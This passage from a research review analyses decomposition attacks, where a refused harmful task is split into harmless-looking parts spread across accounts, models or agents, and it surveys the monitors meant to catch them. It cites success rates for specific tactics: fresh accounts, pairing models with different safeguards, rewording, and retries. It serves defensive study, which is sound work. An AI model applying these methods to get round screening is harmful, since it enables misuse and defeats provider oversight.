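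This increase depends on counting requests rather than people, since the same 8 people go without an answer each time. Sun and colleagues also give a version that caps *f*, the share of legitimate users who never get an answer. Its bound is max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*), which does not depend on *R*. With *f* at 1 per cent and *d* at 0.008, the success rate stays at 0 however often people retry. So a provider that consistently refuses the same part can withstand retries, if it is prepared for more refusals and probably more complaints.

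Practical screeners are rarely so consistent, because a reworded request may get a different decision. Suppose each of three parts has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt. An attacker with one attempt per part gets all three through 12.5 per cent of the time, and an attacker with four attempts per part does so about 82 per cent of the time. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker that learned only from the service's decisions reached a median success rate of 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for one that never adapted. The service can't learn from its decisions in the same way, because it can't tell whether a request it refused came from an attacker or a customer.

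### Ten policies on synthetic tasks

Sun and colleagues built a set of synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks to compare real screeners with the ideal one, and ran the tasks only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task as a whole, the attacker's own weaker model couldn't complete it alone, and a commercial service would answer each part separately. They removed tasks whose parts couldn't be obtained and assembled or had too few comparable legitimate requests, which left 91 tasks with 365 parts.

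Language models then wrote legitimate requests for the same parts, and automatic tests confirmed that the answers did the same job. This produced 11,393 matched requests. The caps allowed a screener to refuse at most 1 per cent of matched requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic, mostly real chatbot conversations.

The ten policies were no screening, eight practical screeners, and one privileged policy that had exact information about what every request provided. Sun and colleagues compared them on 21 of the tasks, with one attempt per part. They also worked out what a screener would achieve if it had information about who pooled the answers.

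| Policy | Attack success rate | False blocks among matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical policy within both caps | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 22.34% |
| Knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

The best practical policy kept a running summary of related requests and judged each new one against it. Three others reduced success to about 94 or 95 per cent but blocked more matched requests than the cap allowed. The remaining four, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor that groups activity across accounts, blocked no matched requests. On 11 further groups of tasks that were new to the screeners, the success rate was at least 99 per cent under every policy within the caps.

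The policy with exact knowledge refused so many legitimate users because it kept one record for all users and blocked any request that would complete a set of parts, even if the other parts had gone to unrelated users. A screener that knew all the requests in advance could have done the same job with a false-block rate of about 17 per cent. When the exact policy kept a separate record for each account, it produced no false blocks but stopped no attacks by someone who used a new account for each part. The last row of the table follows from the definitions, since a screener that knows who holds the other parts can withhold just the final one.

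The practical screeners could mostly identify what a request was for. Five of the eight scoring methods ranked a randomly chosen request for a relevant part above a randomly chosen piece of ordinary traffic 97 to 99 per cent of the time. But the screeners couldn't distinguish the attacker's request for a part from anyone else's.

That last result follows partly from the experiment's design. Sun and colleagues assigned the attacker's role at random among the matched requests and changed nothing visible, so the wording couldn't reveal which request was the attacker's. They justify this by arguing that an attacker can choose any wording that a legitimate user might. But the experiment can't measure how often real attackers blend in this well, and Sun and colleagues couldn't check this against real traffic because public data don't record who pools answers.

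The formulas also assume that the listed parts are the only route to the barred result and that no part serves more than one task. The second assumption raises the estimated loss from stopping everything, which fell from 17.54 to 13.41 per cent when Sun and colleagues let tasks share 80 per cent of their parts. The attacker counts as successful once it holds every part, even if the answers it received don't fit together. All the tasks involve programming, and the results may not carry over to fields such as biology.

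The choice of caps matters even more. Requests for the sensitive parts may be a tiny share of all those a service receives. In one simulated stream, they made up 0.061 per cent of legitimate requests, and the exact policy refused about one legitimate request in 6,400. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring refusals as a share of all legitimate requests makes a burdensome policy look mild, because the refusals still fall on the same small group of people.

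The theorems rule out strong protection that places little burden on people who need the same parts for legitimate reasons. A provider can still get strong protection if it is willing to refuse most of those people, and it might reasonably do so to prevent a catastrophe. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's public model already blocks most biology research tasks, which is far more than 1 per cent of the comparable requests.

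### One provider, one gateway or many operators

Sun and colleagues modelled a single service and didn't compare it with an agent network. Their model can be extended to networks, but their experiments don't test the resulting inferences.

A single provider that reviews account histories can refuse the third part to someone who requests all three from one account. This wrongly blocks no one if, as Sun and colleagues assume, no legitimate customer needs all three parts. However, a security company might well need them all.

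If the person uses three accounts, the provider may still link them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI companies that were copying its models' abilities. However, banning accounts didn't keep their owners out. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one reselling service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

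Those campaigns also averaged more than 600 exchanges per account, so they left far more evidence than three single requests would. When linkage fails, the provider returns to an 80 per cent success rate with 2 false blocks.

Now suppose three narrow agents supply the parts and every customer request passes through one gateway. The gateway's records contain the same requests and accounts, so the same limits apply. The number of agents doesn't affect *D*, which depends on how many legitimate users want each part.

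The gateway would also detect hand-overs between agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* includes an efficient procedure for working out everything a set of capabilities can produce together, so a gateway with information on which capabilities one party held and how they combine could quickly check whether the set was dangerous. It would still miss anything that users combined outside the network.

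A gateway could have one advantage over a general system, which lets the user divide a task into parts that many other people want. Agents that accept only a fixed list of jobs would give the user fewer ways to divide it. If every remaining division included a job that few legitimate users wanted, *D* would be small and the provider could stop the task with few false blocks. This would work only if the agents refused work outside their roles, and agents that run on general models may not.

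Screening works worst when three independent operators share no information. They would miss even someone who used the same name and card with all three, because none of them could link the requests. A single provider could link them, and would have stopped this person without wrongly blocking anyone.

The operators would also distribute their false blocks inefficiently. If each accepts 2 false blocks and acts alone, they refuse the attacker with probabilities of 20, 10 and about 7 per cent, and the attacker gets all three parts about 67 per cent of the time. A single provider could accept the same total of 6 false blocks, all on part A, and reduce the attacker's success rate to 40 per cent. To match that, the operators would have to learn that A is the part in least demand and agree that only the one offering it will refuse requests. If several operators offer the same part, the attacker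 also gets more attempts at it.

Operators could try to recover the missing link between requests by sharing identities. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, in a peer-to-peer system without a logically centralised authority, one party can always present many identities, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) calls Sybil attacks a basic threat to open agent networks, and reports that existing work hasn't fully solved how to tie together a user, an agent's code and responsibility for what the agent does.

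The central directory that Tomašev and colleagues propose would supply the kind of authority Douceur described. If the operators also pooled their request histories, the network could at best link requests as well as a single provider that checked identities.

Sun and colleagues suggest other ways around the limits they identify, including charges or rate limits that make new identities harder to obtain, and restrictions on what users can do with the outputs. A single provider could adopt these measures at least as easily as a network, since it wouldn't need to persuade competitors to do the same.

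## Experiments on assembling harmless parts into a harmful whole

In Sun and colleagues' theorems, an attack succeeds once the attacker holds every part. Researchers have to test separately, by experiment, whether the attacker can then combine the parts into anything useful.

A complete experiment would measure three success rates on the barred tasks: what the attacker manages alone, what it manages with separately obtained parts, and what it would manage if the strong model refused nothing. The share of the denied ability that the attacker gets back is then

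recovery = (with parts − alone) / (unrestricted − alone).

If an attacker succeeds 45 per cent of the time with the parts, 10 per cent alone and 80 per cent with unrestricted access, the parts recover 35 of the 70 percentage points that unrestricted access would add, or half. Most of the published experiments leave out the unrestricted rate, so they can show that an attacker gains from the parts, but not how much more it would gain with unrestricted access.

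### Two models with different safeguards

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) compared attackers who had only a strong commercial model, only a weaker open-weight model, or both. In one set of 300 tasks, the attacker had to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Using Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B together, the attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent at most using either model alone. Claude nearly always refused, while Llama usually complied but wrote code that failed the task.

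The gain might have come simply from dividing the work, since small tasks are easier than large ones. To check this, Jones and colleagues also divided the tasks and gave every part to a single model.

| Weaker model | Alone, whole task | Alone, divided task | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

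Division alone barely helped Llama and made the other two models worse. Claude 3 Opus scored zero by itself, with or without division. So access to models with different safeguards mattered much more here than division. A second set of 130 coding tasks was a partial exception. On those, division alone raised the smaller Claude 3 Haiku's score from about 4 to 11 per cent, though the best pair of models reached 22 per cent.

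The 43 per cent figure comes from the pair with the largest gain. Mixtral could do a quarter of the tasks by itself, and adding the strong model raised its success rate by only six percentage points. Combining models also helped produce images that the stronger model's developer doesn't allow. On one group of requests, the pair succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the weaker model working in stages.

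All of these models are now old. People labelled the images, but a language model wrote the coding tasks and GPT-4 judged whether the resulting programs worked, because expert judges would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3 to 43 per cent is too large for judging errors to explain. That seems fair, but the exact rates are less reliable. The comparison also lacks an unrestricted version of Claude 3 Opus, so it is unknown how much of that version's performance the combination recovered.

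The weaker models were open-weight, so an attacker would have access to them whether the strong abilities were in one screened system or spread across a screened network. Jones and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people could also combine models with different tools, information or specialisms, which would be close to an agent network.

### Questions that models really do refuse

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) noted that newer strong models don't refuse the sample hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues had published. (Davis Brown is also the first author of the 2026 monitoring study mentioned earlier.) They tried to build a benchmark from questions whose answers were actually being withheld. They generated thousands of hazardous multiple-choice questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models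 got wrong, and that several strong models willing to answer agreed on. About 1 per cent met these criteria, which left 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

The attacker in the main experiment was a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, that scored about as well as guessing. The figures below are for biology and come from the better of two versions of the attack, in which Brown and colleagues trained the small model to split questions into parts.

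| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with separately obtained parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

The large rise in GPT-5's score exaggerates what the attacker gained, because a refusal scores zero, whereas guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent. An unrestricted strong model would score close to 100 per cent, because Brown and colleagues used the agreement of such models as the answer key. On those assumptions, the attacker recovered (51 − 25)/(100 − 25), or roughly a third, of the gap between guessing and an unrestricted model. For o3-mini there was little to recover, since it answered most questions anyway.

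Much of the loss probably came from refusals. GPT-5 answered only 48 per cent of the separate parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42 per cent, and the attack worked better on models that answered more of them. So judging requests one at a time still helped, at least against a weak attacker that often failed to make its requests look ordinary.

On an older set of questions that strong models answer without objection, splitting a question into parts gave worse results than asking it directly. An attacker would therefore split a question only when models refused to answer it directly.

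The gain on cybersecurity questions was smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing fewer of those questions, so less was being withheld. With only 15 questions, each one is also worth almost seven percentage points, so the difference between the two fields may not mean much. More generally, choosing the right answer from a list is easier than assembling a working program, because someone can do it with incomplete information.

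### Agents that act

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful work rather than answer questions about it. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks developed from 101 hand-written seed tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. The tasks take place in a simulated company with real database, messaging and file-storage software. A task counts as a success only if every required change has happened. Automatic rules settle about three quarters of these checks, and an AI judge helps decide the rest. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 91 per cent of a sample.

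The seven agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. When given whole tasks, all except the Qwen3-Coder-30B agent refused 88 to 96 per cent of them and completed at most 2.8 per cent. When given the parts separately, these six agents refused at least one part in 6 to 17 per cent of tasks and completed 42.7 to 68.3 per cent. The Qwen3-Coder-30B agent refused far fewer whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7 to 32.0 per cent when the tasks were split.

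This seems to conflict with the control in the 2024 study, because one agent did all the parts of a given task, though another model, GPT-4o, had divided the tasks. A likely explanation is that the company's systems kept the results of each part, so the harm was complete once the last part was done, and nobody had to combine the parts afterwards. Jones and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, needed a model that was both willing and able to produce the finished program. If this explanation is right, an attacker has much less need for a second model when the work consists of actions that accumulate in one place.

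Between 68 and 97 per cent of the divided tasks that failed did so without any refusal, because an agent operated the software wrongly or left something out. Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5 mini. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. I expect such errors to become rarer as agents improve, so it would be odd for a defence to depend on them.

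As a control, a small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted all 253 whole tasks. It completed none, which shows that the tasks needed a capable agent. Like the earlier studies, though, the experiment had no unrestricted version of a strong agent for comparison. The agents also began each part with no memory of the other parts, so the results can't show what a provider would notice by reviewing an account.

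### What goes wrong in assembly

The high attack success rates that Sun and colleagues reported apply only to tasks that had already passed a test of assembly. They started with 491 programming tasks. The attacker's own model divided each task and requested each part once, and automatic tests then checked the parts and the finished program. Only 262 tasks, or 53 per cent, worked from start to finish. None of the failures came from refusals, so an attacker with a goal drawn at random from the original list would have failed almost half the time even without screening.

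Faulty parts seem to explain most of the failures. Of 2,149 parts, 1,845 (86 per cent) passed their tests, and the average task had about 4.4 parts. If parts failed independently, all the parts of an average task would work about half the time (0.86 to the power 4.4), close to the 53 per cent that Sun and colleagues observed. Joining working parts may therefore have caused very few failures, although the paper doesn't separately count the tasks that failed only at that stage.

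This kind of loss is also easy to reduce. If each faulty part got a second, independent attempt, about 98 per cent of parts would work and more than 90 per cent of tasks would succeed. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a part that is hard the first time is probably hard the second time, but with software people can find out which part is broken.

### The cost of coordination in ordinary work

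Studies of legitimate work also indicate how much a group of agents loses by dividing a task. Many early comparisons favoured groups because they let several agents work at length but gave the single agent one quick attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies to correct for this. Groups had beaten one quick attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single-model baselines that used this kind of voting or had a similar budget to the group.

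Agents use a lot of text to communicate. If five agents each answer a question, read the other four answers and then answer again, the exchange uses as much text as 20 separate answers from one model, assuming each answer is as long as the question.

Discussion can also make good agents worse. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, a round of discussion makes a wrong agent right with probability *a* and a right agent wrong with probability *b*. A round lowers average accuracy whenever that accuracy exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, the threshold is two thirds, so one round lowers an average accuracy of 80 per cent to 76 per cent.

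Agents have more to gain from talking when each holds different information. In the extreme case, as with the three shares of a secret in Goertzel's scheme, any two agents together can work out nothing about the answer, but all three can work it out with certainty. This resembles a prohibited task whose parts are useless individually. But the agents still have to share the right information and interpret it correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a puzzle among agents running on an open-weight model, their discussions reached the correct answer more often than a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but less often than picking one of the four options at random would.

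How well groups of agents perform compared with a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports on 260 configurations with matched computing power. Groups did up to 9.2 per cent better at finding things on the web, where agents can search in parallel, and 39 to 70 per cent worse at planning, where each step constrains the next. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that need several linked steps, given equal amounts of reasoning. They expect groups to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the group can use more computing power.

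By contrast, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small agents were about as accurate as much larger single models. One team built on a model with 8 billion parameters took 7.9 seconds per question, while a single model with 32 billion took 32.9. This matters more for misuse than the average penalty does, because an attacker may not need the screened system if well-organised small open-weight models can do the work of a larger one.

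Equal-cost comparisons are also more relevant to a business than to an attacker, because an attacker who can't get the whole task done directly may be willing to pay several times as much to get it done in pieces. The planning results are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that tasks with tightly linked steps split up poorly. But the performance losses were measured under a fixed computing budget, and a larger budget might recover some of them.

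### When the result has to work in a laboratory

Biology is the field where having to assemble the parts outside the computer is most likely to protect people. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 to over 17 per cent.

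The laboratory results were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

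The companies' safety classifiers were off, and participants could switch freely among models from three developers. This nearly unrestricted access gave them no measurable advantage on the complete workflow. The difference between "unrestricted" and "alone" in the recovery formula was therefore about zero, so restricting access would not have denied an attacker any ability that could be recovered by requesting parts separately.

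That reading needs some caution because there were only nine successes. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people completed the step with AI than without it in 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

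The usual explanation for such results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues give a less reassuring explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, their November 2026 analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on which materials and methods to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Hands-on skill may still be a barrier, but bad advice accounted for part of the apparent skill barrier in 2025, and newer models are reducing that problem.

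Software experiments can test assembly directly, because running the finished program shows whether it works. None of these studies does the same for physical tasks. The biology benchmarks assess only written answers, and the laboratory trial gave people whole models rather than separately obtained parts. A direct test would use a harmless workflow and compare people who had an unrestricted model with people who could get only separate answers. Ideally, some participants would be trained biologists, because novices working alone are probably least able to spot a wrong answer or fill a gap between two parts, while a trained biologist might need only one part that they couldn't work out themselves.

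## Experiments on screening across many accounts and agents

An attacker who can assemble the parts still has to collect them, and network-level screening might detect that activity. A standard monitor, usually a language model that scores how suspicious a single conversation looks, misses this activity when each conversation contains only one ordinary part.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains when no single conversation shows the whole goal. They tried two harmful objectives on nine models and counted an attempt as successful if the attacker got at least half of what the objective required. The average success rate was 18.7 per cent when the attacker asked for everything in one message, 26 per cent over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 per cent over separate sessions. But separate sessions made no real difference for at least two of the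 models.

A monitor with memory keeps some record of earlier activity and evaluates each new request together with the parts of that record that seem relevant. The designs below differ mainly in what they store and how they select related earlier requests.

### Grouping activity from all users

Brown and colleagues built such a monitor for cyberattacks in their May 2026 study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. The monitor handles each request in four steps.

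1. A standard monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average of each existing group of earlier activity, which may come from any user. It adds the conversation to the nearest groups, or starts a new group if none is close.
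4. Each group keeps its most suspicious members. If the new request scores fairly high by itself, or its group has built up enough moderately suspicious activity, a second language model reads the request beside those earlier ones and allows or refuses it.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses anything that scores above 0.8, and the system sends a group to the second judge when its five highest scores add up to at least 2. Five conversations that score 0.45 would each pass the standard monitor, but their total of 2.25 would send the group to the second judge. Comparing new requests with group averages keeps the system fast. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 500 groups, each request needs 500 comparisons instead of 100,000.

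For the attacks, Brown and colleagues had a weaker open-weight model direct GPT-5.2 agents that weren't given the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but up to 40 per cent with the agents' help. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that divided the task within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those that spread it over several accounts.

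They then hid the attacks among records of agents doing harmless coding and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The larger mixture had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
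|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, stricter setting | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100, stricter setting | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the larger mixture, memory raised the share of attacks caught by about 11 percentage points with the same number of false refusals, or roughly halved false refusals with the same number of attacks caught. A third of attacks still got through at the gentler setting. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage shrank as the harmless background grew, and a large provider's background would be far bigger than 100 to 1.

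The monitor with memory also acted sooner. In one comparison, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, against 37.2 for the standard monitor. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones earlier, because a missed attack counts at its full length. An attacker may still achieve a lot in 25 steps. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99 per cent of requests, since only the rest had to wait for the second judge.

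Six people with full access to the monitor's internals spent two months attacking successive versions of it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that the monitor sometimes split related activity between neighbouring groups, which delayed review, and kept ambiguous examples in memory too long, which caused false refusals. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. To their surprise, memory also helped against people who weren't dividing a task, because those people tried variants of the same request from several accounts. Brown and colleagues don't think the monitor solves the problem, because an attacker who works hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

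### Recording what each account has obtained

Magnet keeps a checklist for each account instead of looking for similar requests. Experts first list the components that each known type of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks the components they contain on the account's checklist, where the marks stay permanently. The system flags the account when the checklist holds a chosen share of the components for any one type of attack.

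Suppose an attack has five components and the threshold is three. An account's first session supplies the first component (10000), the second supplies none (00000), and the third supplies the first and fourth (10010). The account's checklist is now 10010, or two of five. If a later session supplies the fifth component, the checklist becomes 10011 and the system flags the account. Sessions that are harmless or only repeat earlier components don't change the checklist, so waiting or adding ordinary work to the account doesn't help an attacker.

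Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced mix of 336 scenarios, which included attacks, real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks, recall is the share of attacks that the detector flagged, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low.

| What the detector judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
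|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages in the account's history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| The account's checklist (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Both kinds of memory greatly raised recall. The checklist's advantage over the 20 messages is much less certain, because a difference of three percentage points is about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. But when one session's messages filled the history many times over, the checklist's recall stayed between 62 and 73 per cent, while the other detector's fell as low as 43.

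The design has two large gaps. It can only recognise attacks that an expert has already broken into components, and it works only if the attacker keeps one account. Someone who used a new account for each of five components would leave only one mark on each account's checklist. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this and suggest attaching the checklist to something harder to multiply, such as a payment method or a device, but they haven't tested it.

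### Searching the history for related requests

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, describe a system that stores past requests from all sessions in one bank, regardless of account. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the few stored requests most likely to serve the same purpose, and a language model judges the whole bundle. The system raises a flag if the model concludes that the bundle points to a harmful task.

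Parts of one task can be hard to link because they are about quite different subjects. Requests about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration may all belong to one robotics project, but an ordinary search for similar text wouldn't connect them. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model on groups of requests that shared a purpose. On reworded requests, it put 65 per cent of the related ones among its first ten results, compared with 59 per cent for the best general-purpose model they tried, which was more than 25 times larger.

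With five retrieved requests to read, the judging models recognised between 59 and 77 per cent of the harmful cases, and 86 to 95 per cent of their harmful verdicts were right. They recognised far fewer cases with only one retrieved request. Perfect retrieval wouldn't have solved the problem, because the judges still recognised only 62 to 78 per cent when Liao and colleagues gave them five requests known to belong to the same task.

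They also tested the search step against 50,000 real chatbot requests. The top result belonged to the right task about 96 per cent of the time. Adding the parts of 24 competing tasks lowered this to 91 per cent, while adding five look-alike requests for each test request lowered it to 77 per cent. The volume of traffic therefore had little effect on accuracy compared with requests that resembled the attacker's. In the hardest version, the top result was right for 51 to 62 per cent of the harmful requests, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88 to 96 per cent of the harmless ones.

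A provider could skip the search and give one model the entire log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. The model caught 23 attacks and flagged none of the 14 plainly harmless cases, but it flagged seven of the 14 look-alikes. Given only the 50 most informative messages, the same model caught 25 attacks and flagged three look-alikes. After another model reworded the attacks so that each session looked innocent, the detecting model caught 13 of the 26 with the full log and 19 with the selected messages. The full logs fit easily into the model's context, so lack of space doesn't explain the weaker results. The test used only 14 cases in each harmless group and one family of models, so the exact rates mean little, but look-alikes were flagged far more often than plainly harmless cases, as Liao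 and colleagues also found.

### When a flag counts

Most of these studies credit a monitor for stopping an attack at any point. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue that timing matters too, and they credit a monitor only if its first flag falls inside a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it takes the action that completes the attacker's goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and at message 68 it completes the goal by sending stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 71 is too late, because nobody can recall the data. A flag at message 1 comes before there is any evidence, and a monitor that routinely flagged that early would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

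Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, covering divided tasks and attacks that reach the agent through its tools. On the divided tasks, most monitors flagged 78 to 96 per cent of harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10 per cent of harmless ones. But their first flag fell inside the window in only 14 to 50 per cent of harmful transcripts. The monitors that judged the agent's actions rather than the conversation's content did better than most, at 33 to 50 per cent. Nearly all the mistimed flags came before the window.

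That is a somewhat harsh way to score a defence against misuse, because the early flags were on transcripts that did turn harmful, and a provider worried about a catastrophe would be glad to have stopped them. Early flags are a concern mainly because they suggest the monitor is reacting to how a subject sounds. Pramod and colleagues tested this with transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the task became harmful. On most models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these transcripts, though the agent had done nothing wrong.

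The benchmark tests single conversations, and the window for intervening would probably be much narrower if the parts were collected across accounts. If A and B are both common requests, there may be no good evidence until someone asks for C, and answering C completes the set. A monitor would then have only that one request in which to act, which favours designs that decide before the answer is sent over those that review logs overnight.

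### False flags when misuse is rare

In most of these tests, attacks make up a much larger share of the traffic than they would in real use. If 100 of a million sessions were malicious, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would produce 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Only about one flag in 12 would be right, even though this monitor is far more accurate than any tested in these studies.

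Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of Magnet's test scenarios were attacks, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. At the same rates, it would catch 75 of 100 attackers among a million accounts and wrongly flag around 36,000 other accounts. Its precision would fall from 95 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, even though the detector had not changed.

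Whether this is tolerable depends on what the provider does with a flag. Refusing one request in each of 1,000 sessions out of a million does little harm. Having staff read 1,090 flagged sessions at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, which a large company could manage for serious risks. Banning accounts automatically would be much harder to justify, since it would remove 11 innocent customers for each attacker. With 36,000 false flags, reading them would take 6,000 hours, so flags from a monitor like Magnet would need another check before staff read them.

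### Why the results differ from the proved limits

Sun and colleagues proved that a service's own records can't distinguish partners who pool their answers from strangers who don't, and the practical screeners they tested stopped almost nothing within their limits on false blocks. Other monitors catch two thirds or three quarters of attacks, which seems to conflict with this result, but the studies made different assumptions about whether the monitor could link an attacker's requests and whether ordinary users wanted the same parts as the attacker.

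| Study | How the monitor links requests | Ordinary users who want the same parts |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Similar content, across all accounts | Probably few: the background was mostly everyday coding and web tasks |
| Isak and Dressman | One account per attacker | Probably few: the background included general conversations |
| Liao and colleagues | Shared purpose, across all sessions | Few in the main bank, then look-alikes added on purpose |
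| Sun and colleagues | Content and account records, but the attacker can use new accounts | At least ten for every part |

Recognising a part is nearly the same as recognising the attacker when hardly anyone else wants that part. Most of the screeners that Sun and colleagues tested were good at recognising parts but couldn't pick out the attacker among people who wanted the same part.

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary users directly, on tasks that the screeners hadn't seen before. With one ordinary request for each of the attacker's, the best policy within the caps reduced the attack success rate to about 40 per cent. With between 11 and 12 ordinary requests for each of the attacker's, no policy within the caps got the rate below 99 per cent. Even at the one-to-one ratio, attackers who could try each part up to five times succeeded 84 per cent of the time. The favourable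 results are therefore compatible with the theorem, and an operator could find out which applies to a given task by counting the legitimate customers who ask for its rarest part.

Results from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system from earlier in the year, support the same point. Its first author, Bowen Sun, also led the work on limits. The system used no account data, and in a dataset of 3.6 million instructions it caught more than 76 per cent of divided tasks while wrongly flagging under 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. In the later tests, the settings that blocked few of the matched requests refused 43 to 63 per cent of unrelated ordinary traffic. Some of that drop in performance may be due to the change of subject, because Sun and colleagues didn't retrain the system for programming tasks.

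None of these experiments compares an agent network with a single system, and a network might change both conditions. Orchestrators routinely split honest work into narrow requests with little context, so ordinary traffic in a network would look more like an attacker's. But an honest orchestrator has no reason to hide that its requests belong together. If it labelled each request with the same verified customer and task, the network could treat requests without these labels as more suspicious, which is close to the favourable case in Sun and colleagues' theory. A single provider could ask its customers' orchestrators for the same information.

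### Privacy and sharing between companies

Every monitor with memory has to examine what people do over time, and nearly all of those people are innocent. Brown and colleagues' second judge reads excerpts from other users' conversations when judging the current one. Liao and colleagues' system needs a searchable bank of past requests, and they list consent, retention, access and auditing as problems a provider would have to solve before using it. They also warn that the system might block a harmless request after combining it with unrelated requests from other people. Magnet could keep less text, since its checklist contains only marks, but a record that an account has three of the five components of an attack is also sensitive, especially if it is wrong.

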